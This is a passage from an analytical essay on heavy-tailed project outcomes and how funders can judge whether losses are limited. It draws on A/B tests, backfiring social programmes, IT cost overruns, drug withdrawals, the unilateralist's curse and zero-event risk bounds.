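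The correction can be large, as it was for insecticide-treated bed nets. The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* estimated that $1,000 spent on nets would prevent the loss of 90 years of healthy life. By 2022, estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6 years, one-fifteenth as many. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the drop to errors in the original estimate and some to donors having used up the best opportunities. Nets are still among the best options GiveWell knows of. Deworming had an even higher original estimate, which turned out to be full of errors. GiveWell now thinks deworming most likely has little effect, but has a small chance of greatly raising children's later incomes.

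The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value, and to move rough estimates further. Suppose true values are lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of 1.5, and the estimates contain multiplicative errors with the same spread. Projects estimated at 100 then have a median true value of 10 and a mean of about 18, compared with a mean of about 3 for all projects. The right tail remains after the correction, but it is much shorter than the raw estimates suggest.

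80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion for real programmes. In most of its data, the top 2.5% are 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average. It guesses that the real advantage someone could have identified beforehand is a factor of 3 to 10, probably nearer 3. Including programmes that nobody can measure in advance might widen the range by another factor of 2 to 10, though hardly any data supports that figure.

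### When caution removes the best projects

A funder who responds to these problems by supporting only projects with solid evidence and broad agreement may miss the best ones, because they may look odd. In 2009, Union Square Ventures turned down Airbnb, which lets people rent out rooms in their homes. Fred Wilson, a partner at Union Square, later explained that the firm couldn't picture "air mattresses on the living room floors" replacing hotel rooms.

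Losing a few projects like this can cancel out a lot of good judgement. Suppose the values of projects are lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of 2, so the average is 7.4. A panel correctly rejects the bottom half, but also rejects the top 5% because they seem too strange. The projects it accepts average only 5.6, so the funder would have done better by choosing among all the applicants by lottery. With a σ of 1, the panel does better than a lottery, averaging 2.1 instead of 1.6. Caution therefore loses the most value in the fields with the heaviest right tails. This supports Pace's advice, provided the strange projects the panel rejected were not also the most harmful ones.

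### A long tail with a poor average

Even when a few projects produce most of the gains, the average project may be a bad investment. A lottery has an extremely long right tail and a limited loss, yet players lose money on average. The top 1%'s share of the total measures how unequal the gains are, but not whether they exceed the costs. The 110 technology companies had a very heavy tail, and without Microsoft they barely beat an index fund.

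When most of the gain comes from a few projects, high-variance careers are hard to judge from experience. If one project in 100 is a hit, someone who attempts five in a lifetime has about a 5% chance of ever having one. A funder needs to back about 230 projects for a 90% chance of at least one hit. A risk-neutral person might still be right to try, but a string of failures would be almost as likely if the advice to try was good as if it was bad.

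## How often projects do harm when both directions are measured

Measuring the left tail requires data that would show losses as readily as gains. Such data exist for website changes, some social programmes, and the budgets of large projects. Start-up returns are unsuitable because investors can lose only their stake.

### Changes to websites

A company can show a new version of its website to a random half of its visitors and the old version to the rest, then compare what the two groups do. This is called an A/B test or online experiment, and it is a randomised trial, often with millions of participants. Microsoft alone now runs about 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

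*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that about a third of the ideas in the company's early tests produced a significant improvement, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things significantly worse. People had presumably proposed most of these ideas because they expected them to help. If none of the ideas had any effect, only 2.5% would have looked significantly harmful by chance.

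A few tests are harmful on purpose. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* argues that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, should run some tests that briefly make the service worse so that engineers can learn from them. Such tests slightly inflate the share of tests that do harm.

Success rates are lower for some other products. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. These figures don't show how many of the other ideas did harm and how many had no significant effect. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that 80 to 90% of 13,000 tests at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect, but that count probably includes harmful ideas, because Microsoft's own figures, which count harmful ideas separately, put only a third of ideas in the no-effect group.

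### The two tails at Bing

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 Bing tests, which on average lasted 11 days and involved 19 million users. The main measure was session success, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The table shows the extreme results on that measure and five others, which the company kept anonymous.

| Measure | Largest loss | Largest gain | Average change |
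|---|---|---|---|
| Session success | −0.22% | +1.53% | +0.001% |
| Short-run measure 1 | −0.23% | +0.83% | −0.002% |
| Short-run measure 2 | −13.02% | +5.88% | −0.026% |
| Short-run measure 3 | −0.47% | +1.25% | −0.003% |
| Long-run measure 1 | −2.16% | +0.67% | +0.003% |
| Long-run measure 2 | −0.48% | +0.43% | +0.003% |

The largest gain is bigger than the largest loss on three of the six measures and smaller on the other three. On session success, the largest gain is seven times the largest loss, as Pace would expect. But the largest loss is more than twice the largest gain on the second short-run measure, and more than three times the largest gain on the first long-run measure.

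Each extreme result comes from a single test, and a faulty test can produce one. In their 2026 paper, Kohavi and colleagues mention a change to the Wikimedia Foundation's donation box that seemed to cut the response by 15%, until a statistician noticed that the software had divided the visitors wrongly. Azevedo and colleagues removed tests with signs of such problems, but may have missed some.

They found very heavy tails on the short-run measures. For session success, they estimated a, which is lower when a power law's tail is heavier, at about 1.15. But they fitted a symmetrical curve, so the estimate can't show whether gains or losses have the heavier tail. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the study as finding that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains.

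A single success can determine whether the average idea looks good or bad. The largest gain in session success, divided by all 1,466 tests, is 0.001%, equal to the average in the table. The other tests therefore average about zero.

Engineers consider the two long-run measures more important, but the tests provide little information about them because the results vary about as much as they would from random error alone. A change that slowly drives users away could easily appear to have no effect.

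The worst ideas may also be missing from the data. Azevedo and colleagues left out tests that ran for less than a week because engineers might have aborted them, as they would have good reason to do if a test was badly hurting users. In some parts of Bing, about a fifth of ideas fail a screening before they reach a live test. The study also left out tests that ran for more than four weeks, which often involved promising ideas, so the right tail may be incomplete too.

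### Keeping the winners

Bing can improve steadily even if its average idea is slightly harmful, because it can discard the bad ones. The curve that Azevedo and colleagues fitted implies that launching 1,000 ideas without testing them would lower session success by about 1.1%, while launching only the good ones would raise it by 6%. Tests of the usual size would miss some good ideas but still secure a gain of about 4.6%. Engineers value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

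So the features the company keeps are, on average, much better than the ones it tried. Someone who looked only at the features now on the site would find few harmful ones and might conclude that engineers rarely have harmful ideas. People can easily make the same mistake about charities or laws if the worst ones have already been abandoned.

Some winning features aren't real improvements. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes them as a mixture of good ideas and lucky results. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that if only 10% of ideas work, about 22% of statistically significant gains are flukes, even in tests with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

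Small tests can also get the direction wrong. As a test's chance of detecting a real effect falls below 10%, the chance that a significant result points the wrong way rises towards 50%. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page apparently raised sales or sign-ups by 337%. The test had only 157 visitors, which gave it a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, itself a large effect. Many charities have samples closer to 157 people than to Bing's 19 million, so they may be unable to tell a modest benefit from a modest harm.

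### Social programmes that backfired

The best-known harmful social programme is probably the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939. Its founder, the physician Richard Clarke Cabot, wanted to keep boys out of crime by giving them a steady adult friend. Researchers matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the chosen boys' homes about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps.

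Joan McCord traced the men about thirty years later and published the results in 1978. Those who had received help were about as likely as the others to have a criminal record, but more likely to have committed a second crime and to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness. About two thirds of them said the programme had helped them, so a charity that relied on their opinions would have counted it as a success.

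McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some differences were likely to appear by chance. She found that the treated men died younger, but Brandon Welsh and colleagues followed up in 2019, when most of the men had died, and found no difference in mortality. The evidence that the programme failed to prevent crime is much stronger than the evidence that it did lasting damage.

The evidence against Scared Straight is stronger because it comes from several trials. In these programmes, prisoners described prison life to visiting teenagers, often aggressively. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine trials with nearly 1,000 young people and could combine the results of seven. Participants' odds of offending afterwards were 1.68 times those of non-participants, with a confidence interval of 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of teenagers would have offended without the programme, that ratio implies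 that 42% would offend after taking part, with an interval of 34% to 50%.

A single trial with about 105 participants would have had roughly a one in four chance of finding a significant difference between 30% and 42%. Counting only the trials that found significant harm can therefore make harmful programmes look much rarer than they are.

Reading Recovery, which received one of the i3 education grants, appeared to help pupils at first but later appeared to harm them. It gives struggling first-graders individual tutoring, at a cost of about $10,000 per pupil according to The Hechinger Report. A randomised trial that began in 2011 found a very large gain in first-grade reading. But a follow-up study found that by fourth grade, pupils who had been in the programme read far worse than similar pupils who had not. Henry May, who conducted both studies, suggested that the pupils had memorised the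 simple words that filled the first-grade test, but that the tutoring had not taught them the phonics they needed for harder words.

Reading Recovery disputes this, saying that it does teach phonics and that the follow-up had data for only 25% of the pupils. If the tutored pupils in that data were 0.3 standard deviations behind, an average gain of 0.1 among the missing three quarters would bring the overall effect to zero. The follow-up is a good reason to doubt that the early gain lasted, but weaker evidence that the tutoring did harm.

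These programmes are remembered because they backfired, so they can't show how often programmes do. Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque's *When Crime Prevention Harms* (2014) surveyed systematic reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, and found statistically significant harm in fewer than 4% of the results. That is only slightly more than the 2.5% that chance would produce if no programme had any effect.

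Stevenson's 122 criminal justice trials should have shown about three significant harms if harmful programmes are very rare, and about 15 if they are common. Applying Welsh and Rocque's rate of harm to those trials gives four or five, which suggests that harmful programmes are rare. However, the reviews covered different studies, and researchers may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass a programme.

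In these fields, significant benefits are several times as common as significant harms. This supports Pace's view of how often projects do harm, but not his view of how large the harm can be. In the example above, Scared Straight would raise offending by about 40%, which is nearly as large as the Chicago counselling programme's early reduction in arrests for violent crime.

### Costs far above the budget

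A sponsor that commits $10 million to a computer system can often lose more than that. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 information technology projects, most of them run by American public agencies. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%, which means it cost three times its budget. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the rest must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

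*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), a larger study covering 4,677 projects, also found that typical projects came in close to budget while a few went far over. Overruns and underruns were about equally frequent, and the median project cost exactly its budget. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their budgets. The most extreme was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

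Underspending can't balance such overruns, because no project can save more than its whole budget. Underspending also isn't always a saving. *Overspend?* (2013), a study of public-sector IT, found a group of "starved" projects that spent 75% less than planned, and presumably many of them also delivered less than planned.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that among IT projects costing more than twice their budget, the ratio of cost to budget follows a power law. Their estimate, reported as 2.3 under a different convention, is equivalent to a value of 1.3 for a, almost exactly the value for start-up returns. Relative to the original stake, the tail of IT cost overruns is therefore about as heavy as the tail of venture capital returns. About 11% of the projects cost more than twice their budget, and at this value of a, one in 20 of those would cost more than 20 times its budget. The tail seems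 to become even heavier among the most extreme projects.

The true tail may be worse than the one in these data, which exclude cancelled projects. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and firms that track their costs carefully and are willing to share them probably manage projects better than most.

Connections between the parts of a system may explain the heavy tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. Half of the components affected no others, but one affected 75. In each project, a random component went over budget, which caused overruns in every component that depended on it, then in the components that depended on those. This is a harmful version of Stevenson's cascade. The total costs roughly followed a power law, even though the size of the initial overrun did not. Since the researchers chose the connections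 themselves, the simulation shows only that such a chain could produce the heavy tail.

### Why sponsors don't stop at the budget

In principle, a sponsor can limit the loss by stopping when the money runs out, but a sponsor who continues can lose more than the original budget. Suppose a system has a budget of 10 and will be worth 15 once it works. After spending 10, the team reports that it needs another 5. An unfinished system is worth nothing, so paying 5 to get 15 looks sensible. The team then makes the same request three more times, and the sponsor agrees each time. The sponsor ends up paying 30 for a working system worth 15, for a payoff of −15. Abandoning the project at the first request would have limited the loss to 10.

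Each decision was reasonable if the sponsor believed the latest estimate, and the sponsor didn't need to consider money already spent. The mistake was to keep trusting estimates from a team that had repeatedly been wrong. If the project fails after the last payment, the loss is 30, three times the original stake.

Stopping a project also doesn't undo the damage it has done to the rest of an organisation. In 2003 the clothing company Levi Strauss set out to replace its old computer systems, with a proposed budget of less than $5 million. During the switch it couldn't fill orders and had to close its three American distribution centres for a week. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that in 2008 the company took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings because of the project. That is more than 38 times the proposed budget. When a company replaces the computer system it uses to ship goods, it risks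 its sales as well as the money it spends on software.

### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that the unexpected benefits of large projects often balance their unexpected costs. In his account, planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them. If they had foreseen the difficulties, they would never have started. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand", because it hides the difficulties until people are committed. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The bamboo it relied on flowered and died soon after the mill opened, and the managers responded by finding new supplies and looking for other plants to use.

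Hirschman drew on a small number of World Bank projects. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested his idea on 2,062 projects, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. But on average, costs were about 39% above forecast and benefits were somewhat below. The surprises were unfavourable overall in nearly four projects out of five. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that ignorance usually leads planners into bad projects, though the pattern Hirschman described occurs in the remaining fifth.

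Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, objected that this test was too narrow. Forecasts of benefits usually cover things like traffic in the first years, whereas Hirschman was interested in skills and uses that nobody had planned for. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its original budget, but an early forecast of ticket sales would have missed most of its value to the city. Ika's point applies especially to long-lived projects, though people could use it to excuse almost any overrun unless someone eventually measures the later benefits.

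A project can also do worse than forecast and still bring a net gain. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200. If it costs 139 and the benefits are 10% below forecast, the net gain is 41 instead of the expected 100. With forecast errors of that size, a project does net harm only if its forecast benefits were less than about 1.54 times its forecast costs. The test is strong evidence that planners are too optimistic, but it doesn't show how many of the 2,062 projects did net harm.

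### Harm beyond the measurements

All these datasets count effects on only some of the people a project affects. An A/B test covers a site's users, and a budget covers the sponsor's money. When Hong Kong's new airport had months of computer problems, the lost business cost the wider economy $600 million, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. That loss would not appear as an overrun in the airport's accounts. Outsiders can also benefit, as when a new railway raises the value of nearby homes, so leaving them out can make a project look either better or worse than it is.

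Slow harms are harder to detect. The average Bing test lasted 11 days, and even the first-grade reading trial ended too early to detect what its follow-up found. A test of either length would have ended before the arsenic from Bangladesh's tube wells caused any cancers.

Even the largest of these samples can miss rare disasters. If 1,466 tests include no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as one in 490, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running 100,000 tests a year would have about 200 catastrophes. The true rate at Microsoft must be far lower, or people would have noticed, but we can't tell that from the 1,466 tests alone. Dmitriev (2016) warned that the danger to users grows as a company tests more ideas, because more faulty features reach users and each test is watched less closely.

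## What limits losses, and what would show that they are limited

Even a large sample of past projects can miss a rare disaster, so a funder who assumes that losses are limited needs some other reason to believe it. The usual reasons are that the law limits what investors owe, that someone can stop or undo the project, that the project is small, or that the money comes in stages. All of these limit some losses, but often not the ones that matter most.

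### Limited liability

Shareholders in a limited company can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the company does more damage than it can pay for, the rest of the loss falls on its creditors, its neighbours or the public. Limited liability therefore limits the shareholders' losses but not the project's total losses, and it may make bad outcomes more likely.

Suppose a subsidiary with assets of 10 has a 1% chance of causing damage of 200, and a precaution costing 1 would remove that chance. The precaution prevents an average loss of 2, so it is worth buying. But the owners can lose only 10, so the precaution saves them an average of 0.1, and they are better off without it.

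Some companies do seem to behave like this. In 1998 the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2019) compares plants whose parents gained protection from the ruling with plants in places where courts already applied a narrow rule. Over the next five years, the first group's ground pollution rose by 5–9% relative to the second's. Akey and Appel found no sign that the newly protected plants were producing more, but these plants had made fewer of the production changes that reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries.

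In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms then did much less environmental harm and produced less. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, adds that small drillers broke fewer water protection rules while large ones hardly changed, and that the small firms with the worst records left the market. Insurance gives a driller a reason to prevent the worst possible spill, though it doesn't make that spill any smaller.

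A grant-maker who says "the most we can lose is the grant" is making the shareholders' mistake, because the grant limits the funder's financial loss but not the harm the project can do. Grant-makers don't get their money back, so a grant of 1 appears in the accounts as a loss of 1 whether the project saves a thousand lives, does nothing or injures somebody. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of losing 200, the accounts would show a loss of 1 even after the disaster.

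### Stopping and undoing

Stopping a harmful project limits the loss only if somebody notices the harm and acts. Medicines are a good test, because doctors report side effects and regulators can ban a drug. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that the median time from a drug's launch to the first published report of harm was 8 years. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was 6 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 years and 3 years. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide.

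These figures leave out harmful drugs that nobody has withdrawn yet, so the true delays may be longer. But some delay is reasonable. In 71% of cases the best evidence was a set of case reports, and a regulator who acted on every such report would ban some good drugs. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* reports that the longest gap between a first reported death and a withdrawal was 56 years, for phenobarbital in Sweden. Doctors elsewhere still prescribe it for epilepsy.

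Delay in stopping a harmful project adds the most harm when the project is growing. If the number of users doubles every year, waiting three more years multiplies the total harm by eight. The people in charge may also be reluctant to stop, as sponsors of projects with large cost overruns often were.

Undoing a project has similar limits. A village can close a contaminated well in an afternoon, but that doesn't cure people who have drunk from it for 20 years. The remedy can also do harm, as the campaign against Bangladesh's wells probably did.

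### Starting small

A small project usually does little damage because it reaches few people, but its small size doesn't limit the damage if the harm can spread by itself. On Christmas Day 1859, a ship reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them on his estate. By 1865 Austin reported having killed 20,000 there. Within about 50 years rabbits had covered an area 13 times the size of their native range, and they now cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year, according to *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022).

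Austin's shipment was ordinary in size and purpose. People had imported rabbits to mainland Australia more than 90 times since 1788 and released at least 30% of those shipments, without starting an invasion. Of the 62 modern rabbits that Alves and colleagues tested, 57 descended from a single introduction, which they traced to Austin's estate. They think this introduction succeeded because Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, whereas the earlier ones were mostly domestic. Farmers had also been clearing land for pasture and killing predators, but that would have helped the other rabbit populations too.

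### Paying in stages

A funder who pays in instalments can stop after a bad early result. Testing in stages can also protect other people. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist largely to find such dangers.

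Suppose a developer tests a drug on 3,000 trial participants and will abandon it if it kills even one of them. Otherwise, a million people will take it.

| Risk of death per patient | Chance that a trial patient dies | Average later deaths, without trials | Average later deaths, with trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 10,000 | under 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 | 74 |
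| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 | 10 |

The trials limit the average loss in this example. Very dangerous drugs fail the trials and fairly safe ones kill few people, so the average number of later deaths can't exceed about 123, whatever the risk is. But this limit holds only if the deaths happen during the trials and doctors recognise the cause. A drug that causes cancer after 20 years would pass, and so would a policy whose harm appears only when a whole country adopts it.

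### Harm to other projects

One project can also lower the payoffs of others, as in Coefficient Giving's example of a badly run advocacy campaign. Suppose 20 other groups will approach the same legislators over the next decade, each with a 30% chance of success, and one dishonest campaign reduces that chance to 28%. On average, this means 0.4 fewer successes across the 20 groups. If each success is worth ten times the cost of the campaign, the lost trust does harm worth four times that cost. No single group would notice the drop of two percentage points.

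Drug withdrawals may have a similar effect, since Onakpoya and colleagues warn that they can reduce public confidence in medicines generally. A project can also crowd out a better one, as Kokotajlo and Oprea warned. If a mediocre reading scheme takes up the only free hour in a school's timetable, pupils miss what a better scheme would have taught them. Failures sometimes help other projects avoid the same mistakes, but only if somebody publishes what happened.

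### The unilateralist's curse

A floor on losses is also less reliable when many people could each start a harmful project. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want to do good and judge a project independently. The curse is that any one of them can start the project alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

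Suppose a project is harmful, and each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good and launching it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that someone launches it. With 20 people the chance is 88%. In the group of ten, one person's restraint does little to help, because there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine goes ahead.

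The 65% figure applies if the ten people make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same report, they would tend to be wrong together, and if they always agreed, the chance would be only 10%. Real groups are probably somewhere in between.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a normally distributed random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, at least one of ten people will launch a project worth −1 about 82% of the time, one worth −2 about 21% of the time, and one worth −3 only about 1% of the time. This is fairly reassuring about the left tail, because the worst projects are the hardest to mistake for good ones. But if the standard deviation is 3, the project worth −3 goes ahead about 82% of the time. Armstrong expects large disagreements especially about rare disasters, because there is little data and people's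 estimates depend on their models.

Bostrom and colleagues use Austin as one example. Many settlers could have released wild rabbits, and Austin reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm". Another example is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. Reversible actions are less dangerous, though people who disagree can waste a lot of effort undoing each other's work.

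### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. This takes time, and they may not know who else is considering the project. They may still disagree afterwards. If the project is to publish something dangerous, sharing the details could do the same damage.

People can instead require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting alone. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. This needs no communication, but each person has to guess how many others could act and how wrong everyone's estimates tend to be.

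A third remedy is to hand the decision to others. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. National laws can take the decision away from individuals within a country, but the most permissive country then determines whether a project goes ahead. If one person decides for everyone, nothing protects the group from that person's mistakes.

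Any rule that blocks bad projects will block some good ones too. The table adds an unusual but good project to the earlier example. Each of the ten people has only a 30% chance of recognising it as good.

| Who has to approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Unusual good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 65% | 97% |
| One person chosen in advance | 10% | 30% |
| At least two of the ten | 26% | 85% |
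| At least three of the ten | 7% | 62% |
| A majority (six or more) | 0.01% | 5% |

If the two kinds of project are equally common and the harm is as large as the gain, requiring two approvals gives the highest average payoff of these rules. If the harm is three times as large, requiring three is best. A majority vote does badly in both cases because it stops nearly every unusual project. It does much better when good projects are easier to recognise. If each person had a 70% chance of recognising a good project, a majority would approve it 85% of the time. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, where people underestimate projects as often as they overestimate them, majority voting comes close to the best possible result.

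Giving everyone a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, so that good projects are blocked too often. If each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it.

The main objection to all these remedies is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists people who did great good by acting without general approval, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that fear of punishment and the habit of deferring to others already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the past might not have been better if everyone had conformed, but suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures.

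The objection is reasonable, but some of its examples don't fit. The curse arises among people who share a goal but disagree about whether an action serves it, and slave owners didn't oppose Tubman because they judged the common good differently. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about Galileo and the Catholic Church. Armstrong's position seems about right for medicine and business, where society already has ways to catch mistakes and gains from letting people try things that will probably fail. He thinks extra caution matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and weakly regulated areas, and puts future AI in all three groups. Another commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would keep the unusual ideas and add a check before anyone carries them out.

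### What a clean record shows

Surgeons often report that none of their patients has had a certain complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that if something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This rule works well when n is above 30.

To derive the upper limit, let p be the chance of disaster in each project. The chance of no disaster in n independent projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%, because at any higher p the chance of a clean record would be below 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

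A funder that has had 300 projects without a disaster can therefore rule out only disaster rates above about 1%, and a 1% chance of losing 200 was enough to turn the earlier example from a good bet into a bad one. If a project's average payoff without disasters is G, and a disaster loses L, the funder needs about 3L/G projects without a disaster to show that the average payoff is positive once disasters are included. With a G of 1.45 and an L of 200, that is about 414 projects. With an L of 20,000, it is about 41,000. The funder can use the record to put an upper limit on how often disasters happen, but needs another source to find out how large they could be.

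The past projects also have to resemble the next one. In 1858 an Australian could have counted 90 importations of rabbits without an invasion, which puts an upper limit of about 3.3% on the chance that the next shipment would cause one. But that limit applied only to further shipments of mostly domestic rabbits, and Austin's rabbits were different in a way that few people would have thought important.

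The limit on the disaster rate also depends on how many disasters observers would notice. If they would notice only a share d, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). For example, if they would miss half, 300 projects with no known disasters give an upper limit of 2%. If the harm typically takes ten years to appear, a project that ended last year adds almost nothing to n.

However, a funder who mistakes the upper limit for the most likely rate will turn down good projects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid rather than conservative", which means combining the record with whatever else is known and using the whole range of possible rates. A funder who starts by considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should expect a rate of 1/302, or 0.33%, after 300 clean projects. At that rate, the example with a loss of 200 has an average payoff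 of +0.79. If the funder has the same record but also knows of 200 similar projects elsewhere, four of which ended in disaster, the combined rate is 4 in 500, or 0.8%, and the average payoff is −0.15.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several upper limits together makes the estimate even more overcautious. If none of three kinds of disaster has happened in 300 projects, the upper limit is 1% for each kind and also 1% for all three together. A funder who added the separate limits would arrive at 3%.

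### Why short records look too good

Suppose one in 500 projects of some type loses 1,000 units and the rest gain 1 each. The true average is a loss of about 1. If many funders each back 50 of these projects, about 90% of them will see no disaster and report an average gain of 1. Most of the others will see one disaster and an average loss of about 19. The average across all the funders is correct, but most of their individual records are too favorable. This will usually happen when the left tail is long, because a typical short record leaves out the rare events that pull down the average.

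Funders that have a disaster may then close or stop backing such projects, and a survey of the funders still active would find almost no disasters. A long right tail has the opposite effect, so a few dozen projects with neither a hit nor a disaster are poor evidence about either tail.

Collecting more data helps much less than people expect. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations make an average as stable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. A power law with a tail exponent (a) of 3 requires 543 observations. With a tail as heavy as the 80/20 rule's, where a is about 1.14, it takes more than a billion. The tails of start-up returns and IT overruns are nearly as heavy, with an a of about 1.3.

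### Counting projects or explaining the limit

A funder would need 3 million projects without a disaster to show by counting that disasters happen in fewer than one in a million projects. The funder could instead support such a claim without any past projects by explaining why the loss can't exceed some amount, but the explanation may be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

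P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in 1,000 may be too low for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction.

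Experts make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The same problem arises with smaller projects. The organiser of a tutoring scheme for 50 pupils could reasonably argue that bad lessons waste at most a few dozen hours of each child's time, but that limit doesn't cover the harm done if a tutor abuses a child. Background checks and open doors reduce that risk, while the number of lessons barely affects it.

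A claim that losses are limited is much safer when it rests on several independent arguments than on one. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. Several theories imply that any such black hole would quickly decay. If they are wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have already produced charged black holes that matter could stop, and the danger would have been apparent. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 0.1%. The real figure would be higher, because arguments by the same people or from the same data are likely to share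 flaws.

Counting small accidents is still a useful check on an explanation of why losses are limited. If the explanation implies that small accidents should be rare and they turn out to be common, it is probably wrong about large ones too. For most charitable projects, a convincing explanation would identify something that keeps the harm from growing, such as a fixed number of participants and effects that can't spread between people. The stabilising forces that make many projects ineffective are a weaker explanation, because nobody knows how large a disturbance they can counteract.

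### What a funder could record

To test whether losses are limited, a funder could write down before each grant the largest loss it could cause, who would suffer it, and what would stop it from getting larger. A loss beyond the stated limit would show that the funder was wrong about what limited losses from that grant. If 300 grants all stayed within their limits, the rate of such errors would probably be below 1%.

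The estimate should include the chance of harm as well as its size. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post, describes a calculator from the research group Rethink Priorities in which users enter both. The default values are a 97.3% chance that a large project to reduce the risk from AI has no effect, and a 30% chance that any effect it does have is harmful. With these placeholder values, the project does net harm on average if the harmful effect is more than about 2.3 times as large as the beneficial one.

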